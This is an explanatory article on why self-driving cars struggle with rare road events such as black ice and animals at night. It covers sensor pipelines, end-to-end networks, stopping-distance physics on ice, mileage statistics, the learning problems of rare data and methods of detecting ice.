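# Why self-driving cars struggle with black ice, animals at night and other rare road events

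## How does a self-driving car turn sensor data into steering and braking?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle driven by sensors and software, which engineers and regulators call an automated driving system (ADS). An ADS does the whole driving task within stated conditions, without a human watching. The idea is fairly old. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a vehicle in 1989 using a camera and a laser range finder. Paid services with nobody at the wheel are much newer. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, has one of the longest records, with more than 200 million miles according to the title of its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The events that still trouble these systems are mostly uncommon ones, such as a patch of black ice, a deer stepping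 out of the dark, or a car that has begun to slide, and the reasons depend a good deal on how the systems work.

### From sensors to brakes

Take a car doing 50 km/h down a city street when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, 20 m ahead.

Cameras record the pedestrian in colour and fine detail, which the car also needs for reading signs and traffic lights. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 133 nanoseconds has travelled 40 m, there and back, and the pedestrian is 20 m away. Many such pulses give the shape of the scene in three dimensions. Radar uses radio waves, which get through heavy rain, fog and dust better than light does, and it also measures how fast the reflecting object is moving. The car tracks its own motion with wheel-speed sensors, satellite positioning and an inertial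 unit that measures acceleration and rotation.

In the classical design, the sensor data next go through a chain of separate programs, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes step by step. Localisation compares the sensor readings with a stored map to fix the car's position. Perception finds the objects in the scene. It puts a box around the pedestrian, labels her as one, and follows the box from frame to frame to work out her position and velocity. Prediction estimates where she and everyone else will be over the next several seconds (she may stop at the edge of the van, or keep walking). The planner then chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds, and a controller converts that path into steering angle, throttle and brake pressure. By then new sensor data have arrived, and the cycle starts again.

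Neural networks now do much of this work, especially perception. A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions that use numerical weights, which engineers set by training the network on examples. Most of the multiplications within a layer do not depend on each other, so a graphics processor, a chip that performs thousands of simple operations at once, does them far faster than an ordinary processor.

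Engineers call this design modular. Its big advantage is that they can test and replace each part separately, and can usually find out which part failed. Its weakness is in the connections between modules. Kapse gives the example of a misread traffic light, an error that later modules turn into a wrong path. Information is also lost when every module works as intended. A detector typically passes on a box and a label, so the odd sheen of the road under a pedestrian's feet, visible in the camera image, never reaches the planner. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call such interfaces brittle and add that developers often tune a perception module to score well on detection, which is only weakly related to driving well.

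### One network in place of the chain

An end-to-end model is one neural network trained to go from sensor data to a planned path. Nvidia's Alpamayo 1 is a useful example because its code is public. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how it works. The model takes in the four latest images from each of four cameras, which take ten pictures a second, the car's own path over the past 1.6 seconds, and a short text instruction. One part of the network turns the images into lists of numbers. A second part, a language model, writes a brief line of reasoning about the scene. A third part starts from a random sequence of driving actions and refines it in ten passes, using the images and the reasoning. The output is 64 pairs of numbers, an acceleration and a curvature for every tenth of a second over the next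 6.4 seconds.

The last step converts those pairs into positions on the road using what roboticists call unicycle dynamics, which assumes that a vehicle always moves in the direction it points. The calculation doesn't account for sliding tyres, so the car may not reach those positions if it loses grip.

Companies disagree about how far to rely on end-to-end systems. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the shift to 2024, when Tesla replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network in version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Wayve and Waabi as taking the same approach. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads onboard software at Waymo, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety standard. Waymo's cars use a separate program to check every proposed path against physical limits and traffic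 law.

Modular and end-to-end systems differ less than this suggests. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company also trains the parts of its model together, passing the error signal back through all of them, but the model still outputs explicit objects and lanes for the checking program to use. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reaches the conclusion in its title, which seems about right. Guan and colleagues likewise count a system as end-to-end if its developers train the whole system to improve the final path, whatever its internal structure. For rare events, the practical difference is in diagnosing failures. If a modular system hits a deer, an engineer can check whether the detector missed it, but a pure end-to-end model may have no separate detector to check.

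### What computing power buys

At 90 km/h a car covers 25 m every second, so a delay of 100 milliseconds between image and command means it travels 2.5 m before the wheels respond. Larger models tend to handle a wider range of scenes, but they take longer to run. A faster processor lets engineers use a larger model without adding delay, or shorten the delay with the same model.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashDrive*, found that Alpamayo 1.5, a later version with 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), took 717 milliseconds to turn images into a path. A car at 90 km/h travels about 18 m in that time. They cut the delay to 151 milliseconds, or about 4 m, largely by reusing results for the three out of every four video frames that the model had already processed one step earlier. They also had a small network draft the reasoning text in blocks for the large one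 to check, skipped refinement passes that hardly altered the path, and stored many of the weights at lower precision. Accuracy fell slightly, with the best of six predicted paths lying on average about 8 cm further from the recorded one. But they measured all this on a workstation graphics card. A car's computer has less power and cooling, and would probably be slower.

Waymo deals with the same problem by distillation, training small "student" models to reproduce the behavior of "teacher" models that are too large to run in a vehicle. It also uses a fast network to fuse sensor data for immediate control, while a slower vision-language model, which interprets images using general knowledge, provides hints about strange scenes. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. The company acknowledges that such language models are too slow to control the car in real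 time. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the conflict between slow reasoning and the need for control within milliseconds as unresolved.

They also argue that the main bottleneck is moving from sensing to reasoning, though they grant that nobody has fully solved perception. This is plausible for a police officer's hand signals but much less so for a thin film of ice, because no amount of computing can recover a measurement that no sensor made. Thirumalai told Axios that "the AI can only make sense of what it sees". He had a motive to say so, since his company's cars carry lidar and radar while a rival's rely on cameras. But he is right, because if two stretches of road return the same signals to every sensor, even a larger network can't tell them apart.

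A faster chip does not supply examples that the training data lacked, either. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the usual training in two stages. Developers first train the model to imitate human drivers, which produces sound everyday behaviour but leaves it weak where examples are sparse or missing. They then reward safe behaviour in difficult cases, some taken from the fleet's records and some from simulation. This helps with cases that somebody has met or thought of. Guan and colleagues explain another problem with imitation, which is that a small error can take the car into a position that the human drivers were rarely in, where the model's next output is likely to be worse, so the errors compound.

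### Where the system may drive, and what happens at the edge

No ADS can handle every condition, so its makers specify an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and times of day for which they designed it. Only a system at level 5, the highest level on the scale engineers use for automation, has an unlimited ODD, according to the international standard *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*. None of the companies described here claims an unlimited ODD for its service.

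The ODD matters most when nobody is sitting ready to take over. Tesla's supervised driver-assistance system can steer, brake and change lanes for an entire trip, but Nebot and Berrio Perez stress that the person in the driver's seat remains responsible and must be prepared to take control instantly. A driverless car cannot rely on a driver, so when it cannot continue, the system itself has to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a safe state that is usually a stop.

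The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of vehicles that drive "without any driver supervision". The manufacturer sets the boundaries of the operational design domain (ODD). The system must recognise them, anticipate leaving them and, on reaching one, slow to a standstill in the safest possible place, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². It can do this only if it detects the boundary. The conditions it must recognise include rain, snow, fog, light, time of day and lane markings, but the regulation does not list ice or road grip among them. The list is not exhaustive, and the regulation mentions road surface condition elsewhere as something to which a control strategy may respond.

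*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) did not change the definitions of operational design domain (ODD) and minimal risk condition. It began lifting the cap of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type, starting with automated valet parking. In the United States, Waymo opened a service in snowy Denver without saying whether its cars will drive in snow, as TNW reported in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*.

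### Friction and stopping distance

The controller can steer and brake the car only through the four small patches where its tyres touch the road. How much force these patches can transmit depends on the friction coefficient, μ, which is the largest horizontal tyre force divided by the load on the tyre. It is about 0.8 on dry asphalt, 0.25 on packed snow and 0.1 on ice, though real surfaces vary.

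A car of mass m presses on a level road with a force mg, where g is 9.81 m/s². With all four wheels braking, the tyres can push back with at most μmg. Dividing by m gives the greatest possible deceleration, μg. The mass has dropped out, so a heavy car gains nothing from its weight. Losing a speed v at that rate takes a distance of v²/(2μg), and the car has already covered v·t during the delay t before the brakes act. The stopping distance is therefore

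d = v·t + v²/(2μg)

The table leaves out the delay and gives the braking part alone.

| Surface | μ | Greatest deceleration | Braking distance from 50 km/h | Braking distance from 90 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.8 | 7.8 m/s² | 12 m | 40 m |
| Packed snow | 0.25 | 2.5 m/s² | 39 m | 127 m |
| Ice | 0.1 | 1.0 m/s² | 98 m | 319 m |

If the system takes a tenth of a second to respond to the pedestrian 20 m ahead, the car stops after about 14 m on dry asphalt, before reaching her. Even with flawless detection and full braking, it hits her at 36 km/h on packed snow and at 45 km/h on ice, having lost little speed.

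Better electronics shorten only the first term of the formula. At 50 km/h, cutting the delay from a full second to a tenth saves 12.5 m, about as much as the whole braking distance on dry asphalt. On ice, the same saving comes out of a stopping distance of 112 m. Reducing speed helps more, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. To brake to a stop on ice within 12 m, its dry-road braking distance from 50 km/h, a car must already have slowed to about 18 km/h when the pedestrian appears.

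The braking figures in the European rule implicitly assume a dry road. Braking at 4 m/s² to reach a minimal risk condition requires a μ of at least 0.41, more than packed snow offers. For a vehicle that cuts in ahead, the Commission assumes that the car takes 0.1 seconds to start emergency braking and another 0.3 seconds to build up to 6 m/s². At a speed difference of 50 km/h, the car must therefore avoid the collision if more than 1.41 seconds remain before impact. With the deceleration available on ice, the same calculation gives about 7.3 seconds. Yet the Commission wants the requirement met "independently of environmental conditions", which no tyre can do on ice. A manufacturer may document other assumptions, but the more obvious course is to exclude icy roads from the ODD, in which case the system must be able to detect that a road is icy.

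Developers do try to account for grip. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes models that distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road, and a system that adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when it detects lower traction. The company gives no figures for how often the models identify the road surface correctly, or how far ahead of the car they can do so.

### Rare, hard to sense, or out of grip

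Crashes on winter nights can have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A network may fail to recognise an unfamiliar kind of animal in plain view of the lidar because the training data held too few like it. More examples would help, or a model that copes better with unfamiliar objects. But extra examples of black ice may add little if the sensors register almost the same thing from an icy road as from a wet one. Once the car is on the ice with somebody 20 m ahead, the tyres will slow it by only about 1 m/s², even if the system has detected everything and chosen the best available action. A lower speed some seconds earlier could have prevented the collision, but the system had to choose its speed without having measured the road's friction coefficient, μ.

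## Why does driving more miles not remove the rare cases?

A company that runs driverless cars can deal with an unfamiliar animal by driving until one of its cars encounters it, then training the network on the recording. This works for events that come up often enough, but less well for the long tail, the very many kinds of event that are each rare but together come up regularly for a fleet.

Some of these events involve strange objects. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, has seen stop signs at naval air stations that make drivers give way to jet fighters. But in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he stresses that ordinary things in an unusual combination cause trouble too. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and then go. But if the pole is loose and a construction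 worker is holding it, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but no fleet will record every way of combining them. Koopman calls anything under-represented in the training data an edge case, however common it is on the road, so a high-visibility vest is an edge case for a car whose developers avoided construction sites.

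### How many miles would be enough?

Suppose that a car has the same small chance F of a fatal crash in every mile. It gets through one mile without a fatal crash with probability 1 − F, and through n miles with probability (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−Fn) when F is small. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below F, a company needs a run without deaths so long that a car with rate F would have had only a 1 − C chance of completing it. Setting e^(−Fn) equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives

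n = −ln(1 − C) / F

At 95% confidence, the numerator is almost exactly 3, so the car must drive about three times the average distance between events without having one.

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for RAND, an American research organisation. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so F is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

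At the time, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo now reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports growth of about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, the fleet would have passed 275 million miles in early July.

This does not prove that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The formula is for a run with no deaths, and federal crash data include at least one. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after an oncoming car struck them. Waymo's car may have done nothing wrong, but the national death rate counts crashes regardless of blame, so a fair comparison has to include this one. Kalra and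 Paddock also give a formula for runs with deaths, and one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate accurate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Waymo would need more than 40 years to drive that far at its present pace, whereas American drivers together do so in about a day.

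Injury crashes are common enough for Waymo's mileage to provide substantial evidence about them. El Español reports Waymo's figures as 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over 271 million miles, that is about 180 crashes, compared with more than 1,000 expected for human drivers. Waymo made this comparison itself, but Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* also describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research body of American car insurers, which found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over 50 million miles. In Austin, however, the institute found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

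An average like this covers only the conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo's 271 million miles are almost no evidence about ice, because they come from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, where roads seldom freeze. If one mile in a thousand was icy, which is probably generous, the fleet drove about 271,000 icy miles. Even if nobody was injured in those miles, the formula would only put the injury rate on ice below one per 90,000 miles, whereas American drivers have about one reported injury per 1.3 million miles over all conditions.

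### Why fixing faults brings shrinking returns

Driving also shows engineers what to fix, but those fixes may not use up the rare cases. The table compares two examples from *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman's (2018) talk for a NASA workshop, in which the same amount of testing has very different results.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Very many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of unsafe surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
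| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Average distance between surprises of any kind | 1 million miles | 1 million miles |
| Kinds that appear in 1 billion test miles | Practically all, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after engineers fix those kinds | No surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million miles |

The two cars start with the same safety record of one surprise every million miles, so a billion miles of testing produces about 1,000 surprises for either. If there are only 100 kinds of surprise, the same ones recur and engineers can deal with them all. With 100,000 kinds, nearly every surprise is of a different kind, so fixing each one perfectly removes only 1% of the danger.

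If hazard kind i occurs at a rate of pᵢ per mile, it stays unseen through n miles with probability e^(−pᵢn). If each kind is fixed perfectly once seen, the remaining rate of surprises is the sum of pᵢe^(−pᵢn) over all kinds. Real roads presumably have hazards of both sorts. A car that faces both of Koopman's lists starts with two surprises per million miles. The first billion miles of testing and fixing bring this down to 0.99, and the second billion bring it down to 0.98. Halving the remaining rate would take about another 69 billion miles.

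A distribution is heavy-tailed when its rare values together carry too much weight to ignore. Whether driving hazards follow one is an empirical question, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. In his 2018 blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he claimed only that a heavy tail "could make it impossible" to reach acceptable safety by driving, finding failures and fixing them.

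Koopman has since become more definite, and now thinks the industry probably won't solve the problem by training in the foreseeable future. He sees its use of remote assistants, people who help a car over a data link when it can't handle a situation, as an admission of this. Remote help seems reasonable for a blocked street, where the car can wait, but it is not much use on ice. Koopman says an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a situation, and the car first has to detect that it needs help.

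### How much has nobody seen yet?

An operator can use its own records to estimate which column of the table is closer to the truth, even without knowing what it has missed. The method is called the Good–Turing estimate, after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose engineers sort the N unusual events in a log into types, and N₁ of those types occur exactly once. The probability that the next unusual event will be of a new type is then about N₁/N.

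This is because any event in the log could have come last. It would then have been new to the engineers only if the log held no other event of its type, which is true of exactly N₁ of the N events. So if 200 of 1,000 logged events are the only ones of their type, the next event has about a 20% chance of being a new type.

In Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the first 1,000 surprises would each be the only one of its kind, so the estimate would be 99%. With 100 kinds, hardly any would be, so the estimate would be close to zero.

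The estimate holds only for the conditions that produced the log. An operator cannot use records from a Phoenix summer to predict how much will be new in its first Denver winter. The estimate also doesn't distinguish harmless events from lethal ones, and it depends on how engineers define a type of event. Almost every event is new if they classify each deer by its exact distance and direction, but almost none is if they classify every deer as "animal". The sensible rule is to put two events in one type if fixing how the car handles the first also fixes how it handles the second, but whether it does depends on how a network learns.

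### Why rare examples teach a network so little

Engineers train a network by reducing its average loss, which measures how wrong its outputs are across the training examples. At each step they take a batch of examples, calculate the gradient, which is the direction in which each weight should change to reduce the loss, and adjust the weights using the average over the batch. If one scene in a million shows a moose on the road and each batch has 1,000 scenes, only about one batch in 1,000 includes a moose. Failing to recognise every moose therefore barely raises the network's average loss.

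Researchers call this class imbalance. The usual remedies are to show the rare examples more often or to give their errors more weight. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, say that existing methods usually handle ratios below 1,000 to one, whereas the ratio in safety-critical driving often exceeds a million to one. If a company corrects for a ratio that large by showing a network the same four recordings of moose 250,000 times each, the network may memorise those recordings instead of learning to recognise moose.

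Liu and Feng call the wider problem the "curse of rarity" and prove a theorem about it. Let ρ be the share of safety-critical scenes in the data, and suppose that ordinary scenes contribute nothing, on average, to the gradient that would make the car safer. Training normally estimates this gradient by averaging over all scenes. An alternative is to set the contribution of every ordinary scene to zero before averaging. Both estimates are correct on average, but the variance of the normal one is at least 1/ρ times as large. If ρ is one in a million, normal training needs at least a million times as many scenes for an equally precise estimate. The contributions of ordinary scenes cancel out only in the long run, and in any one batch they leave a random remainder that can easily be larger than the contribution of the few safety-critical scenes.

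Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, but they define rarity on a logarithmic scale, so an event that is ten times as rare has ten times the variance. They also assume that the size of the gradients does not depend on whether a scene is critical. They expect this to be roughly true at the start of training, when the weights are still random. It is less obvious later, since a network that drives well on ordinary streets should have little left to correct there.

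Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, an article for the driver-assistance company Mobileye, give a reason why ordinary scenes might stay noisy. A driver can often choose between two equally good actions, such as merging left or right, but the recording shows only one. A network that gives each action a probability of 50% is already as accurate as it can be, yet every recording pushes it towards one side or the other. In their mathematical model, 90% of the examples are of this sort. Over T training steps, an event of probability p builds up a signal proportional to pT, while the random pushes add up to noise proportional to √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions of the input. The signal stands out once p√(Td) is about 1, which requires

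T ≈ 1/(d·p²)

An event that is ten times as rare therefore takes a hundred times as many steps to learn. Because it appears only a tenth as often in those steps, the network needs ten times as many examples of it. So a fleet may need more recordings of moose than it once needed of bicycles.

Their result for a whole tail of events is worse. They assume that the frequency of the i-th most common event falls as i^(−β), a pattern also seen in word counts. Halving the share of events that the network has yet to learn then takes 16 times as many training steps with β = 2, and about 1,000 times as many with β = 1.25. Mobileye has an interest in this result because it promotes a rival to pure end-to-end learning, and the model is a simple one with only one hidden layer. The direction of the effect is believable, but the exact exponents probably don't carry over to large networks and other training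 methods.

Koopman's argument depends on there being very many kinds of hazard. Liu and Feng think the shape of the tail is not essential, and their theorem would apply even if a car faced only one rare hazard, such as ice. They add that the problem gets worse as cars improve, because a safer car produces fewer dangerous events to learn from. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), an earlier version of their paper, they explain that the network needs near misses as well as crashes, so that training can reward what worked and penalise what failed.

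Developers can avoid some of this by choosing what to train on. For safety testing, Liu and Feng have developed dense deep reinforcement learning, which they say greatly reduces the variance. But developers have to pick out the critical scenes first. Tesla has proposed doing so by comparing what its software would have done with what the human driver did, though Liu and Feng found no published details. This comparison may well miss black ice, because a driver who hasn't noticed the ice and software that hasn't detected it will do much the same thing until the car begins to slide.

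### What a moose can teach about an elk

Training a neural network on one kind of rare event may also improve its response to similar ones. A network trained on moose learns features such as long legs, a heavy body and movement towards the lane. Elk share these features, so the car may respond better to elk before any car in the fleet has met one. The pessimistic arithmetic leaves this out because it treats each kind of event as separate. The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* states this premise openly, saying that every rare problem is different in kind and that "patching one won't fix the others". The premise does hold for hand-written rules, such as a rule about moose.

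The disagreement is really about how many kinds of surprise a network can learn to handle from one encounter. Suppose that Koopman's 100,000 kinds fall into 1,000 families of 100, and that one encounter with any member teaches the network the whole family. Each family then turns up about once in a billion miles. A billion miles of testing covers about 63% of the families and raises the distance between surprises to 2.7 million miles, compared with 1.01 million if the network had to learn each kind separately. If there are only 100 families of 1,000 kinds each, the hopeless case in the table becomes the easy one, and testing removes practically every surprise.

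A whole fleet can also learn from one car's experience. A person who skids on a shaded bridge learns something that other drivers don't, but if a Waymo car records the skid, the company can retrain its software and send the update to all of its cars, which number more than 4,000 according to Clubic. Waymo estimates that its fleet has already driven the equivalent of more than 300 human lifetimes.

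A network does not have to learn everything from driving. Yu and colleagues argue that models trained on large amounts of general text and images already contain useful knowledge, such as that a child may follow a ball into the road. Liu and Feng note that people typically learn to drive in less than 100 hours. They list better generalisation as one remedy, but warn that language models also generate false information. Generated training data may also help, but Koopman doubts it will be enough.

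The evidence so far is mixed. El Español reports that Waymo's advantage over human drivers has not shrunk as the fleet has grown. This fits the idea that lessons carry over, but it could also be because rare cases cause few of the ordinary injuries that make up most of the count. But Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired article about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses, even though school buses are common in America and Waymo had both the recordings and the fleet. Koopman suspects that end-to-end training makes learned bad behaviour hard to remove, but he calls this speculation.

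*Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. The study turned dashcam videos of American roadworks into simulations and kept 2,201 scenes in which the recorded human drive scored above 90 on the simulator's scale. It then tested planners trained on a million scenarios from an existing driving dataset, with little exposure to roadworks. Each planner received the true positions of the objects around it, so recognition errors could not affect the scores. Three purely learned planners scored 17.7, 24.0 and 32.7. A planner that follows hand-written rules scored 53.0, and a learned planner with a rule-based safety mechanism scored 57.5. All five struggled with the lane changes that temporary lanes require.

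These were research planners, not commercial systems, and roadworks are only one kind of rare scene. Still, the result is some evidence against the expectation that learning carries over to new situations better than rules do.

Developers could run a better test by removing every elk from the training data and measuring how detection of elk changes as they add moose, deer and horses. They could test planning in the same way, by fixing one failure and then checking related cases they had not worked on. An operator could also publish its Good–Turing estimate every quarter, using types defined in advance. If the share of new types falls as the miles add up, and stays low when the service enters another city or its first winter, Koopman's pessimistic example is the wrong model of the road. If the share hardly changes while the mileage doubles, he is probably right.

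Whether training on similar cases helps may well depend on the hazard. An elk looks like a moose on camera, so training on one plausibly helps with the other. But black ice looks like a wet road, and a network that treats it as one will drive too fast.

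## Why is black ice hard to detect before the tyres reach it?

Black ice usually forms when a thin film of water freezes on a road without trapping many air bubbles. The water can come from drizzle, humid air, or roadside snow that melted during the day and ran across the lane. Snow looks white because light scatters off the many small surfaces between ice and air. A clear film has only two such surfaces, its top and bottom, so most of the light that enters it reaches the asphalt, which stays visible through the ice.

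Air temperature is a poor guide to where black ice forms. On a clear night a road radiates heat to the sky, and its surface can freeze while the air at head height is still 2 °C. Bridges lose heat from below as well as from above, and a shaded bend may stay frozen all day. A car can therefore drive for an hour on damp roads and then reach a 30 m stretch of ice.

### What cameras, lidar and radar measure

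Water and ice bend light almost equally, with refractive indices of about 1.33 and 1.31. A film of water reflects 2.0% of the light that hits it from directly above, and a film of clear ice reflects 1.8%. A car's camera mounted 1.5 m above the road views a point 50 m ahead at an angle of less than 2° to the surface. At that angle, the standard equations for reflection show that a smooth film of either substance reflects about 83% of the light, so the camera mostly records a reflection of whatever lies beyond the patch, such as the sky or a street lamp.

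Films of ice and water also darken asphalt in the same way. Some of the light that scatters off the asphalt reflects back down from the top of the film, so the asphalt absorbs more of it. At night, a smooth film reflects most of the headlight beam forwards, away from the car, so icy and wet patches both look black. *Current Non-Contact Road Surface Condition Detection Schemes and Technical Challenges* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists poor lighting among the main weaknesses of cameras for detecting road surface conditions.

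The rest of the image may contain better clues. If the road looks wet but the cars ahead throw up no spray, the road may well be frozen. A network could learn this from examples, but the clue is only available when there are cars ahead.

Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark. But a smooth film reflects much of each pulse forwards, away from the sensor, and the weak or missing return looks much the same for ice as for water. Maanpää, Pesonen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dense Road Surface Grip Map Prediction from Multimodal Image Data* that water and ice absorb their lidar's 903 nm light to different degrees. Both absorb it weakly, though, so a film less than a millimetre thick hardly changes the return.

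Radar is more likely to confuse black ice with a dry road. Liquid water strongly affects radio waves, whereas ice affects them much less, roughly as asphalt does. The waves of a 77 GHz car radar are also about 4 mm long, longer than most black ice is thick. In principle, a car could suspect ice wherever the camera indicates a wet road and the radar a dry one. Ma and colleagues describe a 77 GHz radar that classified road surfaces with more than 90% accuracy, but the field tests took place in Telangana, in southern India, where roads don't freeze. They add that most radar research on road surfaces has not gone beyond theory and experiments.

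Zhang, Carballo and colleagues wrote in *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) that changes in the road surface are "usually not picked up by perception sensors". That is still a fair description of clear ice, but less so of snow.

### Sensors built to find ice

Road-weather sensors use near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum, because water and ice absorb some of its wavelengths quite differently. Suppose that light passes down through a film of thickness d, scatters off the asphalt and comes back up. If α is the film's absorption coefficient at that wavelength, the light that returns, as a share of what a dry road would return, is

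R = e^(−2αd)

One such measurement can't distinguish a thick film that absorbs weakly from a thin film that absorbs strongly. But if the sensor measures at two wavelengths and takes logarithms, it can divide one result by the other:

ln R₁ / ln R₂ = α₁ / α₂

The thickness cancels out, leaving a ratio that differs between water and ice. Once the sensor has identified the substance, either measurement gives the thickness. This is harder on real roads because the formula ignores reflection from the top of the film and requires a value for the dry road. Ice close to its melting point often has water on top, which makes it especially slippery and also mixes the signals from water and ice.

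The method works well at close range. Ma and colleagues report that Casselgren, at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, used wavelengths of 1,310 and 1,550 nm to identify water, snow and ice with more than 90% accuracy. They also mention a Chinese highway system with a reported accuracy of 100%, which suggests that the test was easy.

Distance is the bigger problem for a car. A sensor from Chongqing University of Technology worked at 3 to 5 m, and a car at 90 km/h covers 5 m in a fifth of a second. The car needs about 108 m to slow to 50 km/h before reaching the ice if it brakes at a comfortable 2 m/s². The light returning from a rough surface weakens with the square of the distance, so a sensor aimed 100 m ahead receives about 1/400 of what it would receive from 5 m, and the shallow angle reduces this further. Ojala and Seppänen (2023), in *Lightweight Regression Model with Prediction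 Interval Estimation*, also say that optical road sensors are generally too expensive for consumer cars.

Sensors can also use polarisation to detect a film. Light that reflects off a smooth surface vibrates more in one direction than in others, and at Brewster's angle it vibrates in one direction only. This angle is 53.1° from the vertical for water and 52.6° for ice, so close that a slightly misaligned sensor, or a car pitching as it brakes, could make the two hard to tell apart. A camera 1.5 m above the road receives light reflected at this angle from a point only 2 m ahead. Ice crystals also change the polarisation of light that passes through them, which gives a second signal. Ma and colleagues describe a Chinese prototype that used polarisation to identify the state of the road with 90% accuracy, but somebody had to turn its filter by hand for each measurement.

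An infrared thermometer measures the heat the road gives off. A reading of 3 °C practically rules out ice if the thermometer is accurate, but a reading of −3 °C only makes ice possible, because the road may be dry or salted. Ma and colleagues warn that wind, dust and distance disturb the measurement.

The newest device discussed here comes from aviation. The University of Michigan's *Cars and planes could avoid hazardous ice and freezing rain* (2026) describes two sensors that Professor Nilton Renno and his team developed. One lies flush with the aircraft's skin and emits microwaves, whose frequency shifts when water or ice covers the sensor. The other shines three infrared lasers into the cloud ahead. Water and ice absorb the first two beams differently, so the ratio of their reflections shows whether the cloud contains water or ice. The third beam helps measure the size and number of the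 droplets.

Renno's team tested both sensors on a single-engine plane and a light business jet. He is now adapting the laser sensor for cars, and the university says it could warn drivers of black ice before they start to slide. The physics is sound, but the university describes no road tests, and roads reflect light differently from clouds. Cloud droplets scatter some of the laser light straight back to the sensor, whereas a smooth film of ice hit at a shallow angle reflects most of it away. The university and Renno also have a financial interest in the company that developed the laser sensor.

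### Estimating friction from the tyres

A car already has sensors that respond to grip, namely those that measure wheel speed and acceleration. When a wheel brakes or drives the car, its tread moves at a slightly different speed from the road. The relative difference is the longitudinal slip, κ. In the brush model, a common simplification that treats the tread as a row of elastic bristles, the horizontal force F on a tyre carrying a load N is

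F/N = μ[1 − (1 − Cκ/3μ)³]

Here C is the tyre's stiffness. The formula holds until F reaches μN, when the whole tread is sliding. When the slip is small, the right-hand side is very nearly Cκ, so the friction coefficient μ has almost no effect. This is because most of the bristles are bending rather than sliding, and they bend by the same amount on ice as on asphalt.

With C = 20, a plausible value for a car tyre, a car braking gently at 0.5 m/s² has a slip of 0.26% on dry asphalt (μ = 0.8) and 0.31% on ice (μ = 0.1). At 50 km/h, the speed of the tread differs by 7 or 8 mm per second between the two surfaces. Losing 0.2 mm of tread to wear would change the wheel's speed by about as much. At 0.9 m/s², just below the limit on ice, the difference is much clearer, with a slip of about 0.8% on ice and 0.5% on asphalt, but by then the car on ice has almost no grip left for steering.

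Gentle driving can give a lower limit on the friction coefficient, μ. If a car brakes at 2 m/s² without sliding, μ must be at least 0.2, so the road under its tyres is probably not bare ice. But this doesn't show how much grip the next bend has, and braking hard to test an icy road may cause a skid. Ojala and Seppänen say that slip-based methods typically can't estimate the state of the road accurately until the tyres have slipped severely. Electronic stability control (ESC), which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid from growing, also acts late. Langstrand and Rabi (2023), in *Learning to cooperatively estimate road surface friction*, describe it as reactive because it triggers only once the driver is about to lose control.

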